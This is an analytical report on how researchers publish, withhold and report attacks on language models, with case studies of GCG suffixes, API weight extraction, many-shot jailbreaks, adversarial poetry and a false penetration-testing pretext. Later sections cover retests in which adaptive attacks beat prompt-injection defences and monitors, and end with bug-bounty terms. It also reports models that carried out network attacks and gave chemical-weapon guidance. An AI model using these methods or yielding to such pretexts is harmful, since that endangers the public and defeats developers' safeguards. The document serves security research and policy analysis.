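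"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) described a way to generate strings that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. The researchers released their code and the harmful requests used to test it. To reduce harm, they quoted only fragments of the strings in the main text, but they included a complete string in an appendix. Before publishing, they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They expected the printed examples to stop working as a result, but were unsure whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

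Zou and colleagues gave two main reasons for full publication. Handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so publication would add little harm for the time being. The method was also simple and resembled earlier ones, so any dedicated team could eventually have found it.

The second reason relies partly on hindsight. Earlier that year, a team that included two of the GCG researchers had reported that automated searches could not reliably break such models. GCG differs only slightly from an older method called AutoPrompt, yet in one test it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. Skilled people had overlooked this small change, so publication may have given attackers more than the researchers' argument implies, though it also alerted defenders who had overlooked it.

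Releasing the code may have given a finished tool to people who could not have written it, and Zou and colleagues accept that their material could help people produce harmful content. The code probably mattered most to people with moderate technical ability. Running the search takes some programming skill and a fairly powerful computer, and people who lacked these could copy a handwritten jailbreak instead.

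The release also gave researchers a common attack to test defences against. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) attribute slow progress in robustness partly to a neglect of rigorous, standardised testing. Many proposed defences seemed to work until researchers tested them properly. Public attack code makes such testing easier, although a defence that stops GCG may still fail against other attacks.

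Researchers were still citing GCG almost three years later. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), for example, cites it alongside newer automated attacks, including one meant to run in a minute on a single graphics processor. The general problem remains unsolved. Matt Fredrikson, one of the GCG researchers, who now runs an AI security company, said in The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (May 2026) that determined people can still get around models' safeguards, sometimes without much effort.

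### Copying part of a model: published after a fix in 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that someone could work out the last layer of a commercial language model, or just that layer's size, by analysing the model's answers to many queries. Recovering the whole layer of two older OpenAI models cost less than $20, and the researchers estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

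This attack mainly harms the developer, whose trade secrets leak, so the developer has a stronger incentive to act on a warning about it than on one about most jailbreaks.

The researchers set out their timeline in a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had thought of the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial models. They built a working version in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several others that a variant of the attack might affect. Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days. OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers published later that month.

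OpenAI had permitted the tests on its models and confirmed the results. At its request, the researchers withheld the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo (roughly, how many values the model uses internally to represent each piece of text), but they published the widths of three models that OpenAI had retired.

The number did not stay secret for long. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had discovered the same weakness independently, and on 14 March they published an estimate of about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. If they had finished a month earlier, the method could have become public before OpenAI's fix, despite the embargo.

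Google and OpenAI responded by restricting queries that combined two features, one that lets users make chosen words more or less likely and another that reports the probabilities of possible words. This made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. One researcher, whose unrelated experiments suddenly stopped working, complained online that the change had mainly made some research harder, and had heard of no real attempts at theft that it would prevent. On reflection, the researcher partly accepted the decision to report the flaw.

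Carlini and colleagues released some of their code about two weeks after OpenAI's fix. According to the project's description in Ecosyste.ms' *Supplementary code for Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the code imitates the interface from before the fix on a model running on the user's own computer, so that people can study attacks and defences. It contains nothing that can directly extract weights from any commercial interface the researchers knew of.

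The delay doesn't seem to have hurt the paper's reception. It won a best paper award at ICML 2024, according to TWIML AI's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*. Some of the same researchers have since found that commercial interfaces leak other details. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows how to work out which number format a model used for its calculations from one query.

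### Many-shot jailbreaking: rivals told first in 2024

A developer that discovers an attack on its own model can protect its users before anyone else knows. Anthropic had this opportunity with many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long prompt full of invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests leads a model to comply with one more. The attack also worked on other companies' models. In *Many-shot jailbreaking*, published in April 2024, Anthropic said it had already briefed other developers and academic researchers in confidence and added protections to its own systems.

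Anthropic hoped that publishing the attack would speed up work on a fix and encourage developers to share such findings with each other. It also thought that others would probably discover the attack soon, if they hadn't already, because it was simple and researchers had studied shorter versions. Finally, it argued that it was better to start dealing with jailbreaks before models became capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.

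Anthropic trained a model to refuse prompts that looked like the attack, but the model still gave harmful answers once the prompt contained more examples. Checking and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked much better, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. Limiting the length of prompts would have stopped the attack completely, but it would also have prevented people from using long prompts for legitimate work.

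Carlini and colleagues had waited to publish until the affected companies had protections in place. When Anthropic published, it did not claim that its rivals had fixed the problem, and its explanation was clear enough for a reader to repeat the attack without any code. Publication may therefore have left other companies' users exposed. But *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) explains that the basic version required the programming interface for software developers. Ordinary chat apps did not let people insert the invented examples in the right form, which would have put off many casual users.

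Anthropic's argument about catastrophic harm is now the most outdated. In April 2026, the company limited access to its Claude Mythos model because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. A developer that discovered an equally effective jailbreak today could not simply reuse the reasoning from 2024.

### Poems: prompts withheld in 2025

The best-known recent example of withholding involves poems rather than code. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots often answer harmful requests rewritten as poems. The 20 poems they wrote themselves drew unsafe answers 62% of the time across 25 models. They also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests from an MLCommons test set into verse, which raised the success rate from 8.08% to 43.07%.

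GCG helped inspire research on tricking AI with poems, though the researchers needed none of its code. In WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), they described GCG-style suffixes as a kind of involuntary poetry, which made them wonder whether real poetry would have the same effect.

Bisconti and colleagues withheld the poems and printed a harmless one about a baker instead, but they described how they had converted the 1,200 requests. They also offered the full dataset to all the companies involved. Farrant (2025) reported in *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* that, by 1 December 2025, only Anthropic had replied, saying that it was reviewing the study. Google DeepMind said that it was updating its filters to look past artistic form, according to Particle News' *Poetic Prompts Jailbreak AI Models in 62% of Tests,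 Researchers Report*.

The researchers told WIRED that the poems were too dangerous to share, but that writing them was probably easier than people might think. If almost anyone can write such a poem, withholding 20 of them probably protects little. The decision was still defensible, because tested prompts about weapons could save an attacker some effort.

Withholding also attracted publicity. Frank Landymore headlined his article on the decision *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*. Readers who would never have opened the paper learned that poetry worked and was easy to use. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, the researchers reduced the data hazard but may have increased the attention hazard.

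Other critics objected that outsiders could not check the results. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier disagreed with the decision and called on the team to release its data. A commenter there relayed AI critic David Gerard's charge that papers like this were really marketing. Seven of the ten researchers were affiliated with the laboratory of DexAI, a company that evaluates AI safety. That affiliation is a reason to want independent checks, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Such checks matter more because, as MLex reported, the researchers used the results to argue that leading developers were failing to meet the standards of the EU's AI rules.

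The paper itself contains several things that a reader would want to check:

- It describes the increase from poetry as up to 18 times in one place and up to three times in another. By its own figures, the average increase was about fivefold, and only one model's rate rose by as much as 18 times.
- It describes the effect as universal, but one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to the converted poems than to the original requests.
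- It gives no success rate for prose versions of the 20 handwritten poems, so the 62% figure doesn't show how much the verse contributed.
- A table calls these poems the "top 20". If the team picked the most effective ones from a larger set, 62% would overstate how well a typical poem works.

Readers can see these problems in the published tables, but they would need the poems and the models' answers to resolve the last two. They would also need the answers to tell how many were useful to an attacker, since the judges could count an answer as unsafe just for engaging willingly with a harmful request. The team did have people check 600 answers and reported strong agreement with the automated judges.

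Withholding the poems did not stop follow-up research. Within about a month, an outside researcher had taken up the idea in Portuguese, in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025). The original team moved on to stories and reported an average success rate of 71.3% on 26 models in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026). The work also led to the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), a collection of tests that use unusual writing styles. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), researchers removed poetic features one at a time and found that none was necessary or sufficient. They concluded that the attack relies on the combined effect of several irregularities, which suggests that a filter trained to recognise verse would miss many variants.

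By May 2026, the original researchers had used poetry against 31 systems, and The Irish Times had printed a line of verse from a prompt that worked. Some of the withheld material had therefore become public within six months.

### A loophole left open in 2026

In April 2026, researchers at the security company LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if they claimed to be testing its defences. They told Anthropic, but according to The Irish Times, the loophole was still open several weeks later, when the newspaper described it publicly.

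In this case, genuine penetration testers make the same request as attackers, and Anthropic cannot easily tell from a few sentences who has permission. A model that refused everyone would be less useful to the testers. A longer embargo would not have removed this trade-off between the two groups of users.

LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, predicted that a large number of attacks would eventually force AI companies to change their approach. An Anthropic spokeswoman replied that Claude has several layers of protection and that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. The company also monitors how people use its models, which is how it discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The newspaper report gives no count of attacks that used this loophole, so it does not show which side is right.

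The case also supports a prediction by Zou and colleagues that jailbreaks would become more dangerous as language models began to act on their own. GCG mostly got models to produce harmful text, whereas this pretext could get Claude to carry out an attack.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares what the researchers held back with what other people could do anyway.

| Attack | Held back | Developers' response | What outsiders could still do |
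|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes, 2023 | Most complete strings | Researchers expected the printed examples to stop working | Run the released code |
| Model extraction, 2024 | One model's width, and code for live systems | Google and OpenAI restricted the interface | Estimate the width independently |
| Many-shot, 2024 | The whole attack, until Anthropic had briefed others | Anthropic added protections | Repeat the attack from its description |
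| Poems, 2025 | The poems | Anthropic reviewed the study; Google DeepMind said it was updating filters | Write their own poems |
| Claimed network testing, 2026 | Very little | Anthropic left the loophole open | Make the same claim |

In every case, the developer of an affected model knew about the attack before the public did. The outcome depended more on the type of flaw than on what the researchers withheld. The extraction attack relied on a feature that companies could restrict, and doing so hampered the attack for anyone who tried it. The jailbreaks exploited general weaknesses in how models respond to text, which filters could at best partly remedy.

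Three of the teams justified publication partly by arguing that someone else would have found the attack. There is direct evidence for this only in the extraction case, where Finlayson and colleagues did find the attack.

The researchers also drew opposite conclusions from the simplicity of their attacks. Anthropic and the GCG team thought it favoured publication, while the poetry team thought it favoured caution. Both arguments can be reasonable because an attack can be simple to discover or simple to use. Withholding an attack achieves little if it is simple to discover, but publishing one that is simple to use and hard to think of could help many people who would never have thought of it. The poetry attack was simple to use, but nobody knows how many attackers would have thought of it without the paper.

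### Why famous attacks cannot show the effect of a norm

These cases can disprove sweeping claims. For example, the poetry case shows that withholding prompts doesn't always prevent follow-up research, and the extraction case shows that an embargo can lead to a useful fix. They can't show how often either happens, or what would have happened if the researchers had chosen differently.

The attacks differ in more than their release. GCG came with code and the poetry jailbreak came without prompts, but GCG is also an automated method that other researchers can build on and measure against, and it has had more than three years to attract follow-up work, compared with about one for the poetry jailbreak. Any of these differences could explain why GCG has had more influence. The cases are also not independent. Carlini and Milad Nasr helped write both the GCG and extraction papers, so the two release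 decisions may partly reflect the same people's habits.

Studying only famous attacks can also hide the effect of release, because attacks often become famous by attracting follow-up research. Suppose researchers release 100 attacks in full and withhold parts of another 100, and other teams build on 40 of the released attacks but only 10 of the withheld ones. Release would then quadruple the chance of follow-up work. But if only the attacks that others built on become famous, anyone who studies famous attacks will find follow-up work in every case, released or withheld, and will conclude that release makes no difference.

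Some attacks never become public. The Irish Times reports that some people keep the jailbreaks they discover private so that they can use them before companies close the loophole. Others may report a flaw and never write about it, or abandon a paper after a developer objects. Estimating the effect of a norm would require a much larger set of attacks from the same period, chosen regardless of how well known they became.

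## What the record of attack and defence papers shows

For years, Carlini kept a large, unfiltered list of papers on adversarial examples, including them regardless of fame. The list shows roughly how quickly researchers publish. Learning whether release norms affect what they study and how well they test it requires looking at the results when other people retested published defences.

### Counting the papers

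In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) put the number of papers on adversarial examples at more than 1,000. A list of such papers had reached 13,697 when it stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement by Waseda NSL, the Japanese research group that now continues the list. By 1 September 2026, the group had found another 2,806.

| Period | Papers added | Average per month |
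|---|---|---|
| November 2019 to September 2025 | At most 12,700 | At most 180 |
| Mid-September 2025 to June 2026 | 2,360 | 250 |
| July 2026 | 220 | 220 |
| August 2026 | 226 | 226 |

Research was probably faster in 2026 than in 2019, but the table doesn't show when it sped up. If the monthly number rose steadily after 2019, it could have passed 250 well before the Waseda count began.

The two lists also use different methods. The Waseda group trained a simple classifier on Carlini's entries. The classifier scores each new preprint on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, by the words it contains. The group keeps any paper with at least an estimated 40% chance of belonging on the list. In a test on papers held back from training, the classifier ranked a paper from Carlini's list above one from outside it 99.8% of the time.

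The selection of papers is less reliable near the threshold. If the scores are accurate, a paper that scores 40% is more likely to be irrelevant than relevant. The August 2026 list includes a paper that scored 73% on using machine learning to detect attacks on website databases, although its title doesn't mention attacks on machine learning. At least three jailbreak papers scored only 41% to 44%, so others may have scored just below the threshold.

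No change in these counts can be tied to a change in norms. A six-year average can't show whether the pace changed when S&P and USENIX Security set up ethics committees in 2022. USENIX Security introduced its open-science policy in 2025, but the counting method also changed that year, so either could explain a jump then. The lists also mix attacks with defences and don't record which papers came with code.

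### Why researchers wanted open code

Researchers who test defences asked for open code mainly because so many published defences didn't work. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences against adversarial examples, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) urged authors to release their full source code and trained models. They reasoned that even a careful test can contain a subtle mistake that others will find only by running the defence themselves, and that a short conference paper rarely has room for every detail.

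Testing defences took much longer without their code. Three researchers who tested defences from ICLR 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. At that rate, someone with working code could test six defences in the time it takes to rebuild and test one.

The guidelines list failure to release a defence's code among the most serious flaws in a paper, but mention releasing a new attack's code only among points that matter in special cases. Researchers could therefore follow the main advice and still withhold a dangerous jailbreak.

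Carlini and colleagues also applied Kerckhoffs's principle, allowing a defender to keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. A defender could therefore keep random numbers secret if new ones were chosen for each input, but not the design of the defence.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a 2020 study of 13 defences, shows how much testers gained from access to code, which was public or available on request for every defence. One defence detected altered images partly by counting how many steps a standard attack needed to change the model's answer. The researchers became suspicious when a small change to the attack used in the original paper raised its success rate from 8.5% to over 32%, because such a change normally makes a difference of a few points. They found in the code that the attack left out a routine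 step that fixes the size of each change to the image. The paper did not define the attack, so a reader without the code could not have known this. The researchers designed a new attack that reduced the model's accuracy to zero on a standard set of small images without triggering the detector.

By contrast, the researchers left the most computationally demanding version of another defence untested because they could not get a trained copy, and training one would have taken around ten years of processor time.

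The researchers also released the code for their own attacks so that others could re-evaluate the defences. Almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. All 13 defences still failed, so open code and the wider use of adaptive attacks had not been enough to produce sound tests.

### Twelve defences retested in 2025

Testing got worse again when researchers turned to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences. Some targeted jailbreaks, and others targeted prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes.

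For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed. Some attacks used the model's gradients, as GCG does. Others trained a language model to write better prompts, or repeatedly modified the most promising prompts found so far. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences, and they checked all successful attacks by hand.

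| How the defence works | Defences | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for each |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| Filters what goes in or comes out | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
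| Uses a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested, and 76% to 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, had reported 2% on a fixed set of attacks. Many defence papers test only against prompts that worked on earlier models, or run GCG without adapting it to the new defence. GCG is also slow, which encourages researchers to stop early. Its usual settings use 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to produce one short string.

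On a selected set of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors succeeded every time. The competitors' result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean that a typical person would beat the program.

The MELON result is a rare measurement of how much attackers gain from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs a model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions. The automated search beat it 76% of the time without details of this design, and 95% of the time with full details from the paper and code. Publishing the design therefore helped attackers, but keeping it secret would not have made the defence safe.

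The 12 defences were not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results show that the defences can be broken, but not how much computing power an attacker needs. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. They accept that people could misuse their automated attack, but argue that keeping the results private would be more dangerous, because people would keep deploying defences that only appeared to work.

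### A contest for higher success rates

Javier Rando, a security researcher then at ETH Zurich, argued in a 2025 post for ICLR Blogposts that jailbreak research had become a competition for higher scores, like the one around the image-recognition test ImageNet. In his account, a typical paper shows that a new version of a well-known type of attack succeeds about 5% more often. The most common examples are new fictional scenarios for role-play jailbreaks.

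Rando thinks researchers should look for new vulnerabilities instead of better ways to exploit old ones. He points out that people still test defences with the original GCG and not its slightly improved successors. This suggests that the improvements matter little for testing. He would prefer attack papers to break systems that their developers claim are robust, or to explore new kinds of system, such as AI agents.

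He also records three replies from colleagues:

- Researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help decide which projects are worthwhile. Rando agrees that outside advice helps, but thinks that posts like his encourage people to reflect before they start.
- Small improvements bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would like newcomers to work on more promising problems where possible.
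- Models are becoming harder to break. Rando accepts this, but attributes most of the improvement to companies surrounding their models with additional, undisclosed protections. He says that people have still broken every system in some way.

The second reply is the most serious objection to Rando's argument, because writing a repetitive paper can be good training even if others learn little from it. His post is also an experienced researcher's impression of the literature, not a count of repetitive papers.

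### Why progress is harder to measure

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a deeper explanation for the poor state of testing. The version published at ICML in 2026 has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

In older research on images, a typical rule allowed an attacker to change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. This was artificial, but everyone could use the same rules. A jailbreak can use any text, and there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. Automated searches also work less well on text, because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount as it can a pixel.

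If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the one that judges them, both models may fail to detect the same harmful answers. The defence will then get a nearly perfect score even though those answers are getting through.

Many leading models also run on companies' own servers, and the companies change the models without telling anyone. Even if a researcher releases all the attack code, nobody may be able to repeat the result, because the original model no longer exists.

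Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that slower progress is no surprise, because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, since a model only has to refuse to give certain information, whatever the context. They reply to the second that people can split a harmful request into several innocent questions.

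A third objection is that layers of partly secret protection may be good enough in practice. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers protect users, but worry that they also prevent outsiders from testing a system thoroughly. They think newer models have improved mostly against ordinary attacks and hardly at all against the strongest ones. They recommend that researchers either demonstrate a real danger or study a narrow, well-defined problem, and state which they are doing.

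### Does released code steer researchers towards variants?

Attacks seem to attract close variants when they are easy to copy, and public code is only one thing that makes copying easy. If released code steers research, attacks with public code should attract more variants than similar attacks without it. GCG fits this pattern, because it came with code and other researchers produced improved versions. But role-play, Rando's main example of repetitive work, needs no code, and the poetry jailbreak inspired variants within weeks even though the poems were withheld.

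Released code probably has more influence on how researchers test defences. GCG remained the usual test even after improved versions appeared. Researchers may have kept using it partly because it was convenient, but a familiar attack also lets them compare their results with earlier papers. For that reason, they might keep using GCG even if every later attack came with excellent code.

The 2020 study describes the same habit in research on images. Defence papers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The researchers suspected that attack papers had encouraged this by presenting the finished attack without explaining how it was found. They therefore described their reasoning from the first reading of each paper to the final attack. They also asked readers not to copy the attacks as templates, because for any particular attack, someone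 can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

This limitation had already appeared in AutoAttack, a ready-made set of automated attacks. When run on four of the same defences, it only partly broke two that the researchers' tailored attacks broke completely. Explaining how to design an attack may therefore improve later tests more than releasing a finished program does, though it may also teach attackers more.

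### Do withheld attacks leave defences poorly tested?

Weak testing was common even when strong attacks were public. The code for GCG had been available for about two years when Nasr and colleagues published their results, and their attacks relied on existing ideas. The designers of the 12 defences could have run stronger tests with what was already public, so withholding attack code is unlikely to be the main reason for weak testing.

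Withholding attack code could still make the problem worse, because a defence designer without the original code may test against a weak copy, like the one Fang and colleagues' agents made of GTA from its paper alone. Having the code would prevent this mistake, but the designer would still need to adapt the attack to the new defence.

Publishing prompts can also weaken tests. Several of the 12 defences were trained or designed using known attacks, so a low attack success rate on similar prompts may show only that the model had learned to recognise them. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with almost perfect scores on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Maple and colleagues had withheld their benchmark prompts partly to avoid this problem.

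A common compromise is to print an attack's prompts but withhold its code. Defence designers then get a fixed list of attacks, which is easy to train against, but not the program that could search for new ones. For an attack that depends on such a program, this may be the least useful combination for testing. Sharing the program privately with people who build defences would help, provided they adapted it to the defences they were testing.

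A shortage of people who attack defences may matter more than a shortage of attack code. In 2024, Carlini wrote that he had co-written more attacks on adversarial-example defences than everyone else in the field combined. AI agents may help to reduce this shortage. Carlini and colleagues report in the published version of their *AutoAdvExBench* tests that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, broke 30% of real defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. Stronger models should do better, but a defence that survives an agent's attack may still fail when a person attacks it.

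### Incentives, cheap access and closed systems

Publication incentives explain weak testing better than withholding does. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post about the 13 broken defences, Carlini (2020) observed that someone who has spent six months building a defence has no reason to try hard to break it, because if the attempt succeeds, there is nothing to publish. Carlini also thought reviewers favoured papers claiming protection against every kind of attacker and rejected good papers that made narrower claims.

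A shortage of expert reviewers added to the problem. Each of the three main machine-learning conferences had recently received between 50 and 100 papers on defences. If each of 75 papers had a 5% chance of being assigned only inexperienced reviewers, there would be about a 98% chance of this happening to at least one. Carlini suggested that some broken defences were accepted because nobody able to spot the fault had read them.

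These incentives existed in 2018, 2020 and 2025, and each time testers found defences that had been poorly evaluated. They also help to explain Rando's contest, since a higher success rate is easy to describe and easy for reviewers to compare. But incentives and release norms can reinforce each other, because public code makes it easier to produce the small improvements that reviewers reward.

Cheap access to models better explains the number of jailbreak papers. Anyone with a chatbot account can try a new scenario in an afternoon, while a rigorous study of poisoned training data may require training a large language model from scratch, which Rando and colleagues say can cost millions of dollars. Researchers with small budgets therefore have a good reason to study jailbreaks, whatever the norms on releasing code. Cheap access doesn't explain weak tests of defences, however, since it should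 make those tests easier too.

Closed systems make results hard to repeat and compare, but they don't explain why the 12 defences were poorly tested. Only one of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, Model Armor, was proprietary, and it did no better than two of the others. Closed systems probably also distort the literature by making it hard to tell whether a jailbreak stopped working because of a published defence, a private filter or an unrelated update.

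### How a study could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different result, so researchers could test them with separate comparisons.

| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Released code steers research | Follow-up papers before and after an attack's code appears | Close variants increase only after the code appears |
| Withheld attacks weaken tests | Defence teams given the paper alone, with prompts, or with code | Teams with code build defences that better survive new attacks |
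| Publication incentives | Ordinary papers and papers accepted before the results are known | Authors test harder when a failed defence is still publishable |
| Cheap access | Attacks that need only a chatbot and attacks that need costly training | Variants multiply mainly among the cheap attacks |
| Closed systems | The same attacks on a fixed downloadable model and a hosted one | Results disagree over time only on the hosted model |

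Organisers could compare defence teams in an experiment by randomly assigning them different materials about attacks. The attacks would target defences that nobody has deployed, to avoid releasing a harmful jailbreak. Independent testers would then attack the finished defences without knowing what each team had received. The teams' own success rates would be a poor measure, because the experiment is meant to find out whether those rates are misleading.

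Conference rules allow a less controlled test. Researchers could measure how attack papers at USENIX Security changed after its 2025 open-science policy, then compare that with the change over the same period at conferences without such a policy. Suppose the share of follow-up papers that are close variants rose from 30% to 45% for USENIX Security papers and from 30% to 40% elsewhere. The general trend would account for 10 of the 15 percentage points, and the policy might explain the other 5.

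Those five points could still mislead if teams that didn't want to release code had moved to other conferences. To check, the study would need to follow research teams as well as conferences, and to include rejected papers. Some of these are in ICLR's permanent public archive of rejected and withdrawn submissions.

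## How developers' reporting programmes affect what is published

Researchers have agreed by contract to keep some jailbreaks secret, so even a complete archive of rejected papers would miss them. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks too, but only if the researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids revealing findings without the developer's consent.

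In August 2024, Anthropic announced its first programme to pay for jailbreaks. At the time, no technology company had a formal way to pay outsiders for finding safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from the public Safety Bug Bounty it launched in March, and invites researchers to apply to private programmes instead. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safety test, to $50,000. Applicants describe their affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign an NDA. The NDA for the previous round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. Conventional security flaws can now earn much more, up to $172,000 for exceptional ones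 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) has similar terms. It gives accepted applicants free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model and safeguards, and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants can say that they take part, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed.

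Google has excluded jailbreaks from its rewards since it published its first criteria for generative AI (Google, 2023). It kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) also exclude jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

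| Programme or route | Who can report a jailbreak | Reward | Publication afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Restricted by NDA |
| Anthropic, biological | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone | None | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
| Google | Anyone, through product feedback | None | No NDA |
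| xAI | Anyone, by email | None | No stated terms |
| Meta | Excluded from its programme | None | No stated terms |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher outside the bounties has no safe way to tell a developer about a jailbreak that helps people make weapons. This overstates the problem at Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form where anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats. Anthropic also accepts other jailbreaks by email, although its public security bounty doesn't pay for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say the two paid bounties cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but both companies' pages mention only biology, so someone who found a jailbreak for chemical weapons would have even fewer options than they suggest.

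Smaller companies are often harder to contact. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 11 companies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them. Nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, which mainly harms the developer, accepted reports of it.

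### Complaints about secrecy and grading

Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI. People like them would benefit from the paid, year-round programmes they propose. Readers can check their quotations from the NDAs against the companies' pages, but cannot verify their accounts of personal experience.

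Their main complaint is that the NDAs have no end date. Unlike a researcher under an embargo, someone in Anthropic's biological programme may have to stay silent about a jailbreak that stopped working years ago. Security researchers have similar complaints about ordinary bug bounties. In *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, Schneier (2025) repeats his 2007 argument that coordinated disclosure works only as long as researchers can threaten full disclosure. An NDA removes that threat, which reduces the pressure on the developer to fix the flaw.

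Barton-Cooper and Gleave also consider it unclear whether a researcher who has signed may warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic asks people in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to report a shared vulnerability separately to every affected organisation, but its biological NDA forbids revealing a jailbreak outside the programme without consent. A cautious researcher would ask for permission, and the other companies' models would stay exposed in the meantime. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can warn each other directly through an information-sharing agreement run by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members to disclose how much they use the agreement.

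Developers also grade the reports themselves. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to decide how much to pay, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company has a reason to understate an embarrassing failure. They want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and ideally to let independent experts hear appeals. Attackers could learn what a useful answer contains from a very detailed rubric for biological weapons, so independent appeals may be the safer remedy.

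Their most striking example is an email that Barton-Cooper sent xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. It included redacted evidence that xAI's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore such reports because a record of a known danger could help someone sue them. This motive is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence. One unanswered email also doesn't establish how xAI usually treats reports, or whether anyone there acted on this one.

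### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's cyber programme is much more open than its biological one, and it began after an unusually public dispute over a jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

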